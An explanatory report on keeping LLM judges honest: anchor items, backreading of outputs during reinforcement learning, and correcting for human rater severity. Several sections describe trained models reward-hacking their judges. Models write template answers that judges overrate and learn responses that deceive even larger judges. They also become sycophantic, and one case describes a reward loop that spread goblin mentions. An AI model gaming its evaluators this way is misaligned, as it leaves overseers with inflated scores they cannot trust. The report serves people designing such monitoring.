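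The right number of items depends on what they have to detect. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* suggests that 30–50 items are enough to detect a change of more than 0.05 in kappa for simple labels. That seems optimistic, because with 50 items and two equally common labels, a single changed label can move kappa by 0.04. Some failures are much easier to detect. In Zhang and Yang's tests, checking for identical scores as well as poor separation identified the collapsed Mistral judge in 84% of samples of 12 anchor items and in every sample of 32.

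### Keeping anchor items hidden

Human raters aren't told which essays are validity papers, mainly so that they don't take extra care with them. Pearson's platform therefore delivers each validity paper at a random point within a set interval. With an LLM judge, the aim is to put the anchor items through exactly the same process as live work, with the same prompt, settings and servers, and no label that marks them as tests. If the software caches replies to repeated prompts, developers have to bypass the cache, or the judge will appear stable because the cache keeps returning its old scores.

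Developers also have to keep the anchor items and their scores out of the examples in the judge's prompt and out of the training data for both the judge and the model it scores. A judge tuned on the anchor items could match their human scores closely and still be inaccurate on other items.

Judges may already have seen public material in training. Zhang and Yang asked judges whether they recognized each research proposal and checked the titles they gave. The newer version of Qwen correctly identified 29% of the proposals, compared with 12% for the older one. Checking titles was necessary because Gemma 3 claimed to recognize 36% of the proposals but could not identify them. The gap between the two Qwen versions was 0.155 standard deviations larger on recognized proposals, but these were also older and better rated, so recognition may not have caused the difference.

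Sunkavalli tested for leaks by giving each judge the first 150 words of an essay and comparing its continuation with the real text. None of the 22 combinations of judge and essay collection showed signs of memorization. The test is weak because a model can learn from an essay without being able to reproduce it.

As another check, developers could hold back some unpublished anchor items and have the judge score them only a few times a year. If the judge gets closer to the human scores on the regular set but not on this reserve set, the regular items have probably leaked or influenced the choice of prompt.

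### Renewing the set without losing the baseline

Frozen human scores eventually become outdated. If the developers change what counts as a good answer, a judge that follows the new standard will appear to have drifted. Li recommends periodically relabelling the anchor items against the current standard, but says the best way to do this is an open problem.

New kinds of live work also require new items. During tests, the recommendation team adds its weekly sample of about 300 labelled explanations to its benchmark. After five weeks, the benchmark would contain 1,500 new items alongside the original 900. The judge's average agreement over the whole set could then change just because the items changed, so tracking drift requires a fixed subset.

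The safest time to add anchor items is while the judge is stable, because the same version can score the old and new items on the same day, which gives the new set its own baseline. The people who label the new items should also re-score some old ones, without seeing the earlier scores, to check whether the human standard has changed.

Suppose a team replaces 50 of its 200 anchor items every quarter. The other 150 link each quarter to the next, but after a year none of the original items remain, and small errors in the links may have accumulated. Keeping perhaps 50 items permanently would allow a direct comparison with the first year. Whenever the set changes, the team has to start new running totals because the old baseline no longer applies.

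### What a stable gap can miss

A missing alarm may only mean there were too few anchor scores to detect a change. In Li's sparsest schedule, the judge changed in all 60 streams, but 56 of them produced no anchor alarm.

The average gap can also stay the same while individual scores change. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced 3.1 Pro, the average score for the correctness of chatbot responses moved by 0.008, but the two versions gave the same score to only 70% of the items. Developers therefore need to check the ranking and spread of the anchor scores as well as the average.

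Li's anchor totals combine all topics, so a change limited to one topic is also hard to detect. If a judge becomes more severe on only one of six equally common topics, the average shift is a sixth as large as it would be if the judge had changed on all six, and triggering an alarm takes roughly 36 times as many anchor items.

A judge that always scores 0.2 too low will never set off the alarm either, because the baseline already includes that error.

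Like validity papers, anchor items can't reveal errors on kinds of responses that the set doesn't contain, such as the confident but empty summaries that a model in training might learn to add because the judge rewards them.

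## What can backreading catch when a model is trained against the judge?

Backreading can catch a judge's errors on the new kinds of response that a model learns to write during training. Anchor items can't show these errors because they stay fixed, while training moves the model's responses away from them and towards whatever the judge overrates.

Suppose a judge scores longer answers higher, and this causes few errors in testing because the longer test responses are usually better. Training a model against this judge rewards length, so the model's answers grow until they are far longer than any anchor item. The extra length no longer improves them, but the judge still rewards it. Essay engines also reward features that merely accompany good writing.

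### The rise and fall of true quality

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurement of overoptimization. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of human raters. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of responses and used most of the resulting labels to train smaller reward models. They then trained a language model against a small reward model and tracked the scores from both reward models.

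The small model's score kept rising. The large model's score, which counted as true quality, rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve followed the formula

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*).

*R* is the gain in true quality. The distance *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting values. The constant *α* reflects how much training helps at first, and *β* reflects how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. True quality peaks at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1). If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.4, the peak is a gain of 1.8 at a distance of about 4.5. At a distance of about 12, the gain is back to zero.

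Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, so a model could be trained further against them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in true quality to responses unlike those the reward model learned from. They show that if the reward model's score were true quality plus well-behaved noise, true quality would keep rising, only more slowly than the score. Averaging repeated calls to a judge reduces only random error, so it can't prevent the decline.

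### Recent evidence from LLM judges

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report the experiment most like a backreading program. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with a cheap LLM judge scoring each response against a rubric. Every 20 training steps, the model answered a separate set of 1,000 questions, and both the cheap judge and a stronger one scored the answers. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, which was too expensive for scoring every reward.

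Both judges' scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% and began to fall, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. In a second run, on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

Yang and colleagues treat the widening of the gap, rather than its size, as the warning sign. A cheap judge that was always 29 points too lenient would produce two parallel curves, so constant leniency can't explain why one curve fell while the other rose. The stronger judge might also have become less accurate as the responses changed, so they examined the responses too and found that they had become more similar and more like templates.

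Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* why testing a judge before training isn't enough. On the starting model's medical responses, their weaker judge wrongly credited about 10% of the rubric criteria. Every 25 steps during training, they looked only at the criteria that the judge had begun to credit since the previous check. Three frontier models unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% by the end. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 10%, which is a share of all the criteria, but they describe the credits that training was adding.

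With a stronger judge, the share of wrong new credits stayed between 15% and 21%. The same contrast appeared on an independent medical benchmark, where the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. The judges made familiar mistakes, such as accepting a partial answer or crediting a claim that the response only implied. The mix of mistakes barely changed during training, though there were more of them with the weaker judge.

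### A judge that approved wrong answers

Mathematics problems allow a firmer check because each has a known answer. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then trained the model to make the answers it had accepted more likely and those it had rejected less likely. After two rounds, Zhou compared the judge's verdicts on 1,319 test problems with the known answers.

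| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that were correct | 21% | 20% |
| Gap | 51 points | 74 points |

More than two-thirds of the final gap existed before training, and training added about 23 points. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap hardly changed. This suggests that the judge's rewards widened the gap.

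The model's accuracy was so low because Zhou had it answer without working through the problems. That was deliberate, since the room for this kind of failure depends on accuracy. If a share *a* of the answers is correct, the gap is

gap = (1 − *a*) × share of wrong answers accepted − *a* × share of correct answers rejected.

The gap therefore cannot exceed 1 − *a*. At 20% accuracy the limit is 80 points, and at 84% it is 16. When the model was allowed to reason, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was only about 9 points. Developers should expect the largest gaps on tasks the model usually fails.

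Overoptimization doesn't happen in every run. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with a Gemma model, and in three runs the judge's acceptance rate rose without any gain in accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on graders in reinforcement learning, describes an experiment that planted eight known biases in judges. The models began to exploit six of the biases after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict which weaknesses a model will exploit, so developers can screen judges before training.

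### Revision without training

In two studies, a model repeatedly revised texts using a judge's feedback, with no change to any weights. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026), a model converted pictures of tables into web code, then judged and revised its work seven times. Kim measured each version's similarity to the correct table on a scale from 0 to 1. On 476 financial tables, the average fell from 0.792 to 0.772. On 272 tables from other documents, it rose by 0.002, which could be chance.

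This is better evidence of a weak judge than of overoptimization. When two versions of a financial table differed, the judge scored them equally 49% of the time, and choosing the version it scored highest gave worse results than keeping the first. But in a comparison on 99 tables, quality fell just as much when the model revised its work without the judge's comments, so needless rewriting was enough to cause the loss.

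Zhang and Yang looked for overoptimization in a similar loop and didn't find it. A model revised 40 research proposals over six rounds, using a judge's feedback. Fresh scores from the judge rose by 0.30 standard deviations. For 20 proposals, the researchers also had the model make general improvements without that feedback. Judges from another model family rated the two kinds of revision almost equally, scoring those made with the feedback 0.06 standard deviations higher.

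The result rules out gains specific to one judge of 0.26 standard deviations or more, but gains of 0.10 to 0.25 remain possible. An early look at nine of the comparison proposals seemed to show an effect, but it disappeared in the full sample. The first few readings in a backreading program could mislead in the same way.

The null result probably doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning. A revision changes one text, but a weight update that reinforces a shortcut on one prompt can make that shortcut more likely on every prompt. A model also has far less opportunity to find a weakness in the judge over six rounds than over several hundred training steps.

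### Choosing the outputs to read

To backread a training run, people first take a random sample of the outputs the judge has scored since the last check and score them using the same rubric. Each check needs a new sample because earlier outputs may no longer resemble what the model writes.

Readers should also see extra outputs with high rewards, since training reinforces these most. Recipes like that of *Olmo 3* compare a response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt, so the extra sample should come from the responses that beat their group by the widest margin. A random sample can miss a new trick. If the trick appears in 1% of outputs, 200 random readings have a 13% chance of containing no example.

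The readers shouldn't see the judge's score or explanation, for the same reason that Ofqual's double marking hides the first mark. If a model has learned to persuade the judge, the judge's explanation may be persuasive too. Exploitation can still be detected without the scores. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in the experiment with planted biases, an AI auditor with no access to the judge flagged all six runs in which the model had exploited the judge.

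A rubric score alone won't reveal a fault in the rubric. Even with their stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the starting model. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Readers should therefore give each output an overall score too. If readers agree with the judge's rubric scores but their overall scores are falling, the developers need to change the rubric.

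### Can another LLM do the reading?

A second LLM judge is much cheaper than people, and in the *Rubric Dropout* experiment it was enough to reveal the problem. But different judges can make the same mistakes. In Zhou's main experiment, judges from two other model families also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers after training. In one run, a panel that required all three families to agree still accepted 55% of them, up from 44% before training.

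Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a more serious failure. They trained models against small judges and evaluated the models with a larger judge. When the small judges scored responses without reasoning first, the larger judge's scores eventually fell, which exposed the problem. When the small judges did reason first, the models learned to write responses that deceived the larger judge as well. One small model won about 90% of its creative writing comparisons on a public benchmark judged by yet another LLM, so backreading by an LLM would have shown excellent progress and missed the failure.

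One improvement is to make the judge write its own answer before it assesses the model's. In Zhou's experiment, the judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when the prompt only told it to check the work, and about 1% when it wrote its own answer first. This works only if the judge can solve the problem. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) found that the method made results worse on a task that the judge couldn't solve. The method also needs a definite answer to compare, which essays and advice don't have.

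For open-ended work, people should read the random sample while LLMs search the remaining outputs for suspicious patterns. Anthropic has already used AI summarization tools to review several hundred thousand training transcripts, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of one of its model reports. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what their grader will reward, so reviewers can search for such reasoning. Reviewers can also examine the grader itself. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn a reward model into a readable rubric, which can expose preferences that its developers never intended.

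### Correcting the judge's average

Suppose a judge scores 10,000 recent outputs from 0 to 1, with a mean of 0.80. People read a random 200 of them and score them 0.15 lower than the judge on average. The corrected mean is

0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65.

If the differences between the human and judge scores have a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error is 0.30/√200, or about 0.021. The 95% margin is about twice that, so the corrected mean is 0.65 ± 0.04. This method uses the judge's scores on all 10,000 outputs and needs people only to estimate its average error. Using the 200 human scores alone would give a wider margin of 0.055 if their standard deviation were 0.40.

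If readers add extra high-reward outputs to the random sample, those outputs need a different weight. Suppose the readers add 80 of the 1,000 outputs with the highest rewards. The random sample already has about 20 from this group, so they now have about 100 from it and about 180 from the other 9,000.

| Group | Share of all outputs | Outputs read | Average human score minus judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
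| Highest rewards | 10% | 100 | −0.42 |
| All others | 90% | 180 | −0.12 |

A simple average over the 280 readings gives −0.23, which exaggerates the judge's error because high-reward outputs make up more than a third of the sample but only a tenth of all outputs. Weighting each group by its share of all outputs gives 0.10 × (−0.42) + 0.90 × (−0.12) = −0.15, the same as before. The extra readings mainly improve the estimate for the high-reward group, narrowing its margin of error from about 0.13 to 0.06. They also show that the judge's error is larger for this group, whose outputs training reinforces most.

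Only growth in the gap is evidence of overoptimization, so developers need a first backreading before training begins. If the gap was 0.05 in that first check, also based on 200 outputs, it has since grown by 0.10, with a margin of about 0.06, which is more than chance would readily explain. Readers would need to score about 770 outputs at each check for a change of 0.03 to exceed its margin. Using the same prompts each time, with new responses, can reduce the noise from differences in prompt difficulty.

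### Reading the two gaps together

The table shows the likely explanation for each combination of anchor and backreading results. The backread gap is the judge's average score minus the human average.

| Anchor gap | Backread gap | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | Neither check has found a problem | Continue training and checking |
| Stable | Growing | Training has moved outputs to where the judge is wrong | Pause, read more high-reward outputs, and correct the judge or rubric before going on |
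| Moved | Stable | The judge has changed, but with little effect on its average for current outputs | Find the version change, check the ranking of outputs, and set a new anchor baseline if the new judge is acceptable |
| Moved | Growing | The judge has changed, and the model may also be exploiting it | Pause, restore the old judge, and have it re-score the backread outputs |

In the last case, rescoring the new outputs with the old judge can separate the two causes. Suppose the backread gap has grown from 0.05 to 0.15. If the old judge's gap on the new outputs is 0.07, the version change accounts for 0.08 of the growth and the change in outputs for 0.02. If the old judge's gap is also 0.15, the version change has not affected the average on these outputs, and the growth comes from the model's new responses.

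A growing backread gap with stable anchors can have other causes. The developers may have added a type of prompt that the judge has always scored badly, or the human readers may have become more severe. Comparing results by prompt type tests the first explanation, and slipping some outputs from the first backreading into the current batch tests the second.

### Repairing the run

Before an exam board issues results, it can re-score the essays a lenient rater marked and replace the old scores. In reinforcement learning, by the time backreading finds a lenient score, the reward has already changed the model's weights, and the changed model has written the next batch of responses. Correcting the recorded reward doesn't reverse the weight update or change those responses.

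Pausing training prevents further damage but doesn't undo existing damage, and it wastes expensive computing time if the alarm is false. Continuing to train while waiting for readers is also risky. At the typical speed of the *Olmo 3* run, a two-day wait would mean about 170 more steps, and models have exploited planted biases in fewer than half that many. Developers who can't pause for every check can save checkpoints often and treat the steps since the last backreading as provisional.

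A measure that takes little compute could help decide when to order an early backreading. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those responses became when the rubric was removed. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main runs, this measure reached its best value within 100 steps of the reference panel's peak score. The training judge's score gave no warning that the panel's score had peaked, because it kept rising until the end of the run or close to it.

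Returning to an earlier checkpoint is the only one of the three remedies that removes what the model has learned from bad rewards, but it also discards any real progress since then. In the medical run in *Rubric Dropout*, a team that noticed the problem at step 600 would lose 360 steps by going back to the peak, though the model was worse at step 600 than at the peak. To find the right checkpoint, readers can score saved outputs from several points in the run. With 200 readings at each point, they could rule out a badly damaged checkpoint but probably not choose between two that were 20 steps apart.

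The developers then have to change something before restarting, since the same judge and prompts could lead the model back to the same weakness. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model may not be enough. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the peak. Periodically replacing the reward model with one trained on fresh human labels is more promising. By their formula, splitting the same distance into *k* equal stages, each with a new reward model, adds *βd* ln *k* to true quality. In the example with a peak gain of 1.8, four stages would raise the gain at that distance to 4.3. This calculation assumes that *α* and *β* stay the same at every stage.

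Yang and colleagues tried a cheaper change. They left out a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each step so that no single criterion always earned a reward. Late in training, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from the stronger judge by up to 7 points on science questions and 2 on medical ones. Quality still declined after its peak, so this method reduces the need for backreading but doesn't replace it.

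If nobody has trained on the scores yet, re-scoring stored data works as well as it does for essays. A team that finds an error in a data filter can score the samples again and select a new set. After reinforcement learning, re-scoring can show when the rewards went wrong, and the corrected scores can help train a better judge or a new model from an earlier checkpoint, but they don't repair the current model. Outputs from late in training may also be poor training material, because a model that has settled on one template produces few good alternatives to reward.

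OpenAI has had to use several of these remedies. An April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable after the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal. OpenAI went back to an earlier version, according to *OpenAI GPT-4o sycophancy incident traced to user-feedback reward signal* (2026).

In a later case, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and similar creatures unusually often. *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, an article in The Decoder, reports that the cause was a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. A random sample of 200 responses would have included only about five from the Nerdy personality, so backreading would have needed a separate sample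 for each mode.

OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered texts containing creature words out of its training data. But according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and employees who tested it noticed the same habit. Developers who find a faulty reward therefore also have to trace which other models trained on the affected outputs.

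## Who can check the judge, and how often?

Checking an LLM judge with a second reader works only if the two make different mistakes, as with double scoring in testing. A second LLM costs the least, but current models make many of the same errors. People share fewer errors with the judge, although some score more harshly than others and they sometimes change their minds about what makes a response good.

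### Asking the same model again

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested eight judges on four datasets with known verdicts. Four judges were Qwen3 models of increasing size, and four were successive releases of MiniMax M2. On three datasets the judges chose the better of two responses, and on the fourth they graded single answers on a three-level scale.

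Each panel consisted of several samples from one judge, and the majority verdict became the panel's verdict. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges, errors in repeated samples correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges, where 1 would mean that every sample made the same mistakes.

If a judge is right 70% of the time, a majority of five independent votes would be right 84% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the formula that Yang and colleagues use gives only about 71%. Its predictions were within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy for every repeated-sample panel. Predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 8 points on LLMBar and 9 on PandaLM, another of the datasets.

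The smallest Qwen3 judge was accurate 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This is a poor test of voting because the judge was wrong more than half the time, so five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. The comparison of predictions is better evidence that shared errors limit what panels can gain. Panels that combined different judges also did worse than independent votes would have.

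Newer or larger judges were not reliably better either. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between neighbouring models in the two series. Only two showed a significant gain after correction for multiple tests, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up. No MiniMax release was significantly better than the one before, and the largest difference was 2.2 points. The comparisons could have missed small improvements, but on PandaLM the largest Qwen3 model scored slightly below the smallest. Developers therefore can't assume that an upgraded judge is qualified to check the old one.

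### Asking a different model

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express shared errors as a loss of independent votes. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent judges. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was 91% to 93% accurate on 400 pairs of responses. Their errors correlated at 0.56, which made the three worth only 1.4 independent judges.

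In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found even less independence among nine judges from seven model families. On 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Some of these "errors" may be defensible, because the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people and many of the questions divided those people. People aren't fully independent either, but Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset.

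A weaker model can be a more independent second reader. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the errors of frontier judges and small open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07. The table uses averages from that data to estimate how each type of second reader would perform when paired with a judge that is 92% accurate.

| Second reader | Judge's errors it would dispute | All verdicts it would dispute | Disputes in which the judge is wrong |
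|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, 92% accurate | 40% | 6% | 50% |
| Small open-weight model, 66% accurate | 55% | 35% | 13% |

The small model would catch more of the judge's errors, but it would also flag a third of all verdicts as wrong, usually incorrectly. The frontier model would raise few false alarms but miss 60% of the errors. With either model, people would still have to settle the flagged verdicts and read a sample of the rest.

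Getting AI judges to agree more with each other doesn't necessarily make them agree more with human experts. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had an LLM rewrite the rubric clauses on which five judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. A team that tracked only agreement among judges would have counted the new rubric as a success. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement met the standard for improvement that the researchers had set in advance.

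Models can still reduce how much humans need to read. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method that combines LLM scores with human labels on randomly selected items. The method's limit on false conclusions held even when the researchers made all the judges fail together on about 8% of items. That limit depends on selecting items for human labeling at random, and the judges' accuracy affects only how many human labels the method needs.

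### Correcting for severe human readers

AI projects often hire small, temporary groups of annotators, who may have less training than essay raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) warn in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* that a few unusual raters in such a group can affect the results. They applied many-facet Rasch measurement, which separates a rater's severity from the quality of the work, to a public OpenAI dataset. Fifteen raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, each on a scale of 1 to 7. The 6,312 ratings covered summaries from 19 sources, including language models, human writers and a baseline that copied each article's first three sentences.

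The raters did not agree closely: on 371 summaries with at least two raters, QWK ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. In the raw averages, T5 ranked above all the other models. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries.

The new ranking is tentative. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so a rater who was equally severe on everything would have lowered every source's scores alike. The change in ranking may come from raters who were more severe on some sources than others. It may also come from the method, because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model to each source and the resulting scales may not match. They tried a single model that included the source, but the data could not support it. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

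### How a new reviewer hid an improvement

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) provides clearer evidence that severity can change a conclusion. The study examined an AI agent that interviews job candidates by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, looking for problems such as long delays, interruptions and audio out of sync with the video.

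Reviewer A scored recordings from every batch. From late May, Reviewer B scored about half of each batch, and a third reviewer scored part of one batch. In the batches A and B shared, B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below A's. The raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month over the whole period. Zhang and Esposito adjusted for the reviewers, smoothed the results, and found that the agent's score rose by 0.53 standard deviations from March to August.

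A single correction for B would not have suited every part of the rubric. B was 1.40 standard deviations more severe than A on delays but only 0.13 more severe on the structure of the conversation. B also flagged fewer critical failures than A. Developers who use human readers to check a judge on several criteria therefore need to estimate each reader's severity separately for each criterion.

The adjustment is possible because the two reviewers shared batches. Suppose they score interviews from 1 to 10, with these averages:

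| Batch | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 7.0 | None | 7.0 |
| June | 7.6 | 6.4 | 7.0 |

The raw average hasn't changed, but A's average rose by 0.6, and the June batch shows that B scores 1.2 points lower than A. On A's scale, the June batch averages 7.6. If A had left when B arrived, the only figures would be 7.0 in April and 6.4 in June, and we couldn't tell from the scores whether the agent had become worse or B was more severe.

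The reviewers don't have to score the same recordings, but each reviewer's share of a batch has to be equally difficult on average, which random assignment ensures. The adjustment also assumes that the gap between the reviewers stays the same. It varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across nine shared batches, more than chance would explain, although B was always more severe. To check the result without the adjustment, Zhang and Esposito used A's scores alone and found a similar improvement.

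As in essay scoring, these comparisons can't detect drift that all the reviewers share. If A and B had both become 0.6 points more lenient, the table would look the same even if the agent hadn't improved. Trend scoring could test for this, but Zhang and Esposito instead assume the reviewers' common standard stayed the same.

Support tickets provide some outside evidence of the improvement. From May to September, the ratio of tickets about interviews to tickets about technical problems fell by about 10% a month. Interview tickets still increased, but more slowly than the number of interviews. This supports the direction of the improvement but can't confirm its size, because users' willingness to complain may also have changed.

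Zhang and Esposito treat each version of an LLM judge as a separate rater, so having the old and new versions score the same batch can link results from before and after the change.

### Choosing the interval between checks

Checking too often wastes money, while checking too rarely leaves developers acting on outdated results. Zhang and Esposito balance the two costs with the rule

*h*\* = √(2*c* / (*κq*)).

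Here *h*\* is the best interval between checks, in weeks, and *c* is the cost of one check. The drift rate *q* is the variance that unpredictable changes add to the true score each week. The cost of error, *κ*, is the weekly loss for each unit of squared error in the developers' estimate of that score.

Checking every *h* weeks costs *c*/*h* per week. Uncertainty from drift grows from zero just after a check to *qh* just before the next, so it averages *qh*/2 and costs *κqh*/2 per week. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, which gives the formula.

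Suppose a check costs $200, *κ* is $1,000 and the drift rate *q* is 0.1 per week. The best interval is √(400/100), or two weeks, at which checks and errors each cost $100 a week. Checking either every week or every four weeks would raise the total from $200 to $250 a week, so the interval doesn't need to be exact. A team that overestimated the drift rate fourfold would check twice as often as necessary, but its total cost would rise by only a quarter.

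The formula assumes that each check's measurement error is small compared with the drift between checks, and that developers act on the results. If they would continue training whatever the result, checking has no value, however often they do it.

It also assumes that drift is equally likely to go either way. Overoptimization keeps pushing the judge's error in one direction, so squared error grows faster. If the error grows by *v* each week and developers don't correct for the trend, the same reasoning gives a best interval of ∛(3*c* / (2*κv*²)). If *v* is 0.32, squared error after one week is again about 0.1, but with the costs above, the best interval falls from two weeks to about ten days.

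For a training run, developers can measure the interval in training steps and estimate *q* from successive backreading samples. Suppose they check every 100 steps, and the changes in the backread gap have a variance of 0.0025. If each check has a standard error of 0.021, sampling error accounts for 2 × 0.021², or about 0.0009. The remaining 0.0016 is real movement, which makes *q* about 0.000016 per step. A few checks give only a rough estimate, so it makes sense to start with short intervals and lengthen them if the gap changes little.

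The rule is for changes that developers don't know about. After a planned change to the judge, prompt or rubric, they should check immediately, whatever the schedule.

### How long does an evaluation last?

Zhang and Esposito did not know the cost of a check or of an error at micro1, so they could not calculate the best interval between checks. Instead, they estimated how long an evaluation would stay informative if the firm stopped checking. They excluded changes that coincided with the three recorded updates to the live agent. The remaining movement had a standard deviation of 0.086 per week, in units of the score's standard deviation.

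At that rate, after about five weeks without a check, uncertainty about the agent would reach 0.20, the size of the largest score change around any recorded update. The firm could then no longer tell whether a change that large had happened.

The five-week estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% range from 1 to 21 weeks, because it rests on only 14 batches. Most of the unexplained movement came from a single jump in late May, and when Zhang and Esposito accounted for that jump, the estimated drift rate fell to zero. The results therefore don't support a fixed five-week limit, and they come from an interviewing agent rather than an LLM judge.

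### When people change their criteria

Readers also revise their ideas of quality as they read. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this criteria drift. They watched nine people who had built LLM applications use a tool for designing automatic checks. For most participants, the model's task was to pick out well-known people, places or organizations from tweets.

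Some participants added criteria after seeing a kind of bad output they had not expected. Others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One participant twice failed an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades, so consistent scores can conceal a change of mind.

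The study had only nine participants, in sessions of about an hour, so it can't show how common criteria drift is or whether it would stop with more practice. Shankar and colleagues suspect it would not, because the participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw. They compare this to teachers who adjust a rubric as they find common errors and then regrade earlier work.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found a similar effect among subject experts and ordinary users, who added criteria about formatting and readability after seeing outputs. It raises the question of whether such changes improve the criteria or only reflect the particular outputs people saw. The difference matters in training because the outputs come from the model being evaluated. If readers relax a requirement because the model keeps failing it, some of the model's apparent improvement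 comes from the lower standard.

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) shows how a repeated item can expose drift in human ratings. In the study, 63 researchers rated AI-generated research ideas from 0 to 10 in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Both rounds included the same human-written idea, and the researchers didn't know it would return. Between rounds, the team tuned its system to choose ideas that matched the first-round ratings.

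The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round, but ratings of the unchanged idea rose by 0.44. After subtracting each person's change on that idea, the difference was −0.16, with a 95% range from −0.77 to 0.45, so the experiment provides no evidence of a gain but can't rule one out. The rise for the unchanged idea could also be chance. Individual ratings were so inconsistent that one person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points to stand out from normal variation. A program therefore needs many readers or many repeated items.

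Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much each of eight criteria, such as originality and clarity, contributed to the overall rating. These weights did not detectably change. They should have changed if readers had adopted new priorities, whereas a general rise in leniency would not affect them.

### Telling a revised standard from drift

A revised standard and drift can both change the scores of old responses. A revision is a deliberate decision that someone can write down, while drift happens without one. To separate them, developers can have readers score the same old responses with the old and new versions of the rubric. They should randomly assign each reader to one version so that nobody has to forget one standard while applying the other.

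Suppose 60 of 100 old responses originally passed, and the new rubric relaxes one requirement. The table shows two possible results.

| Result | Pass with old rubric now | Pass with new rubric now | Change from drift | Change from revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 75 | 0 | +15 |
| Second | 72 | 75 | +12 | +3 |

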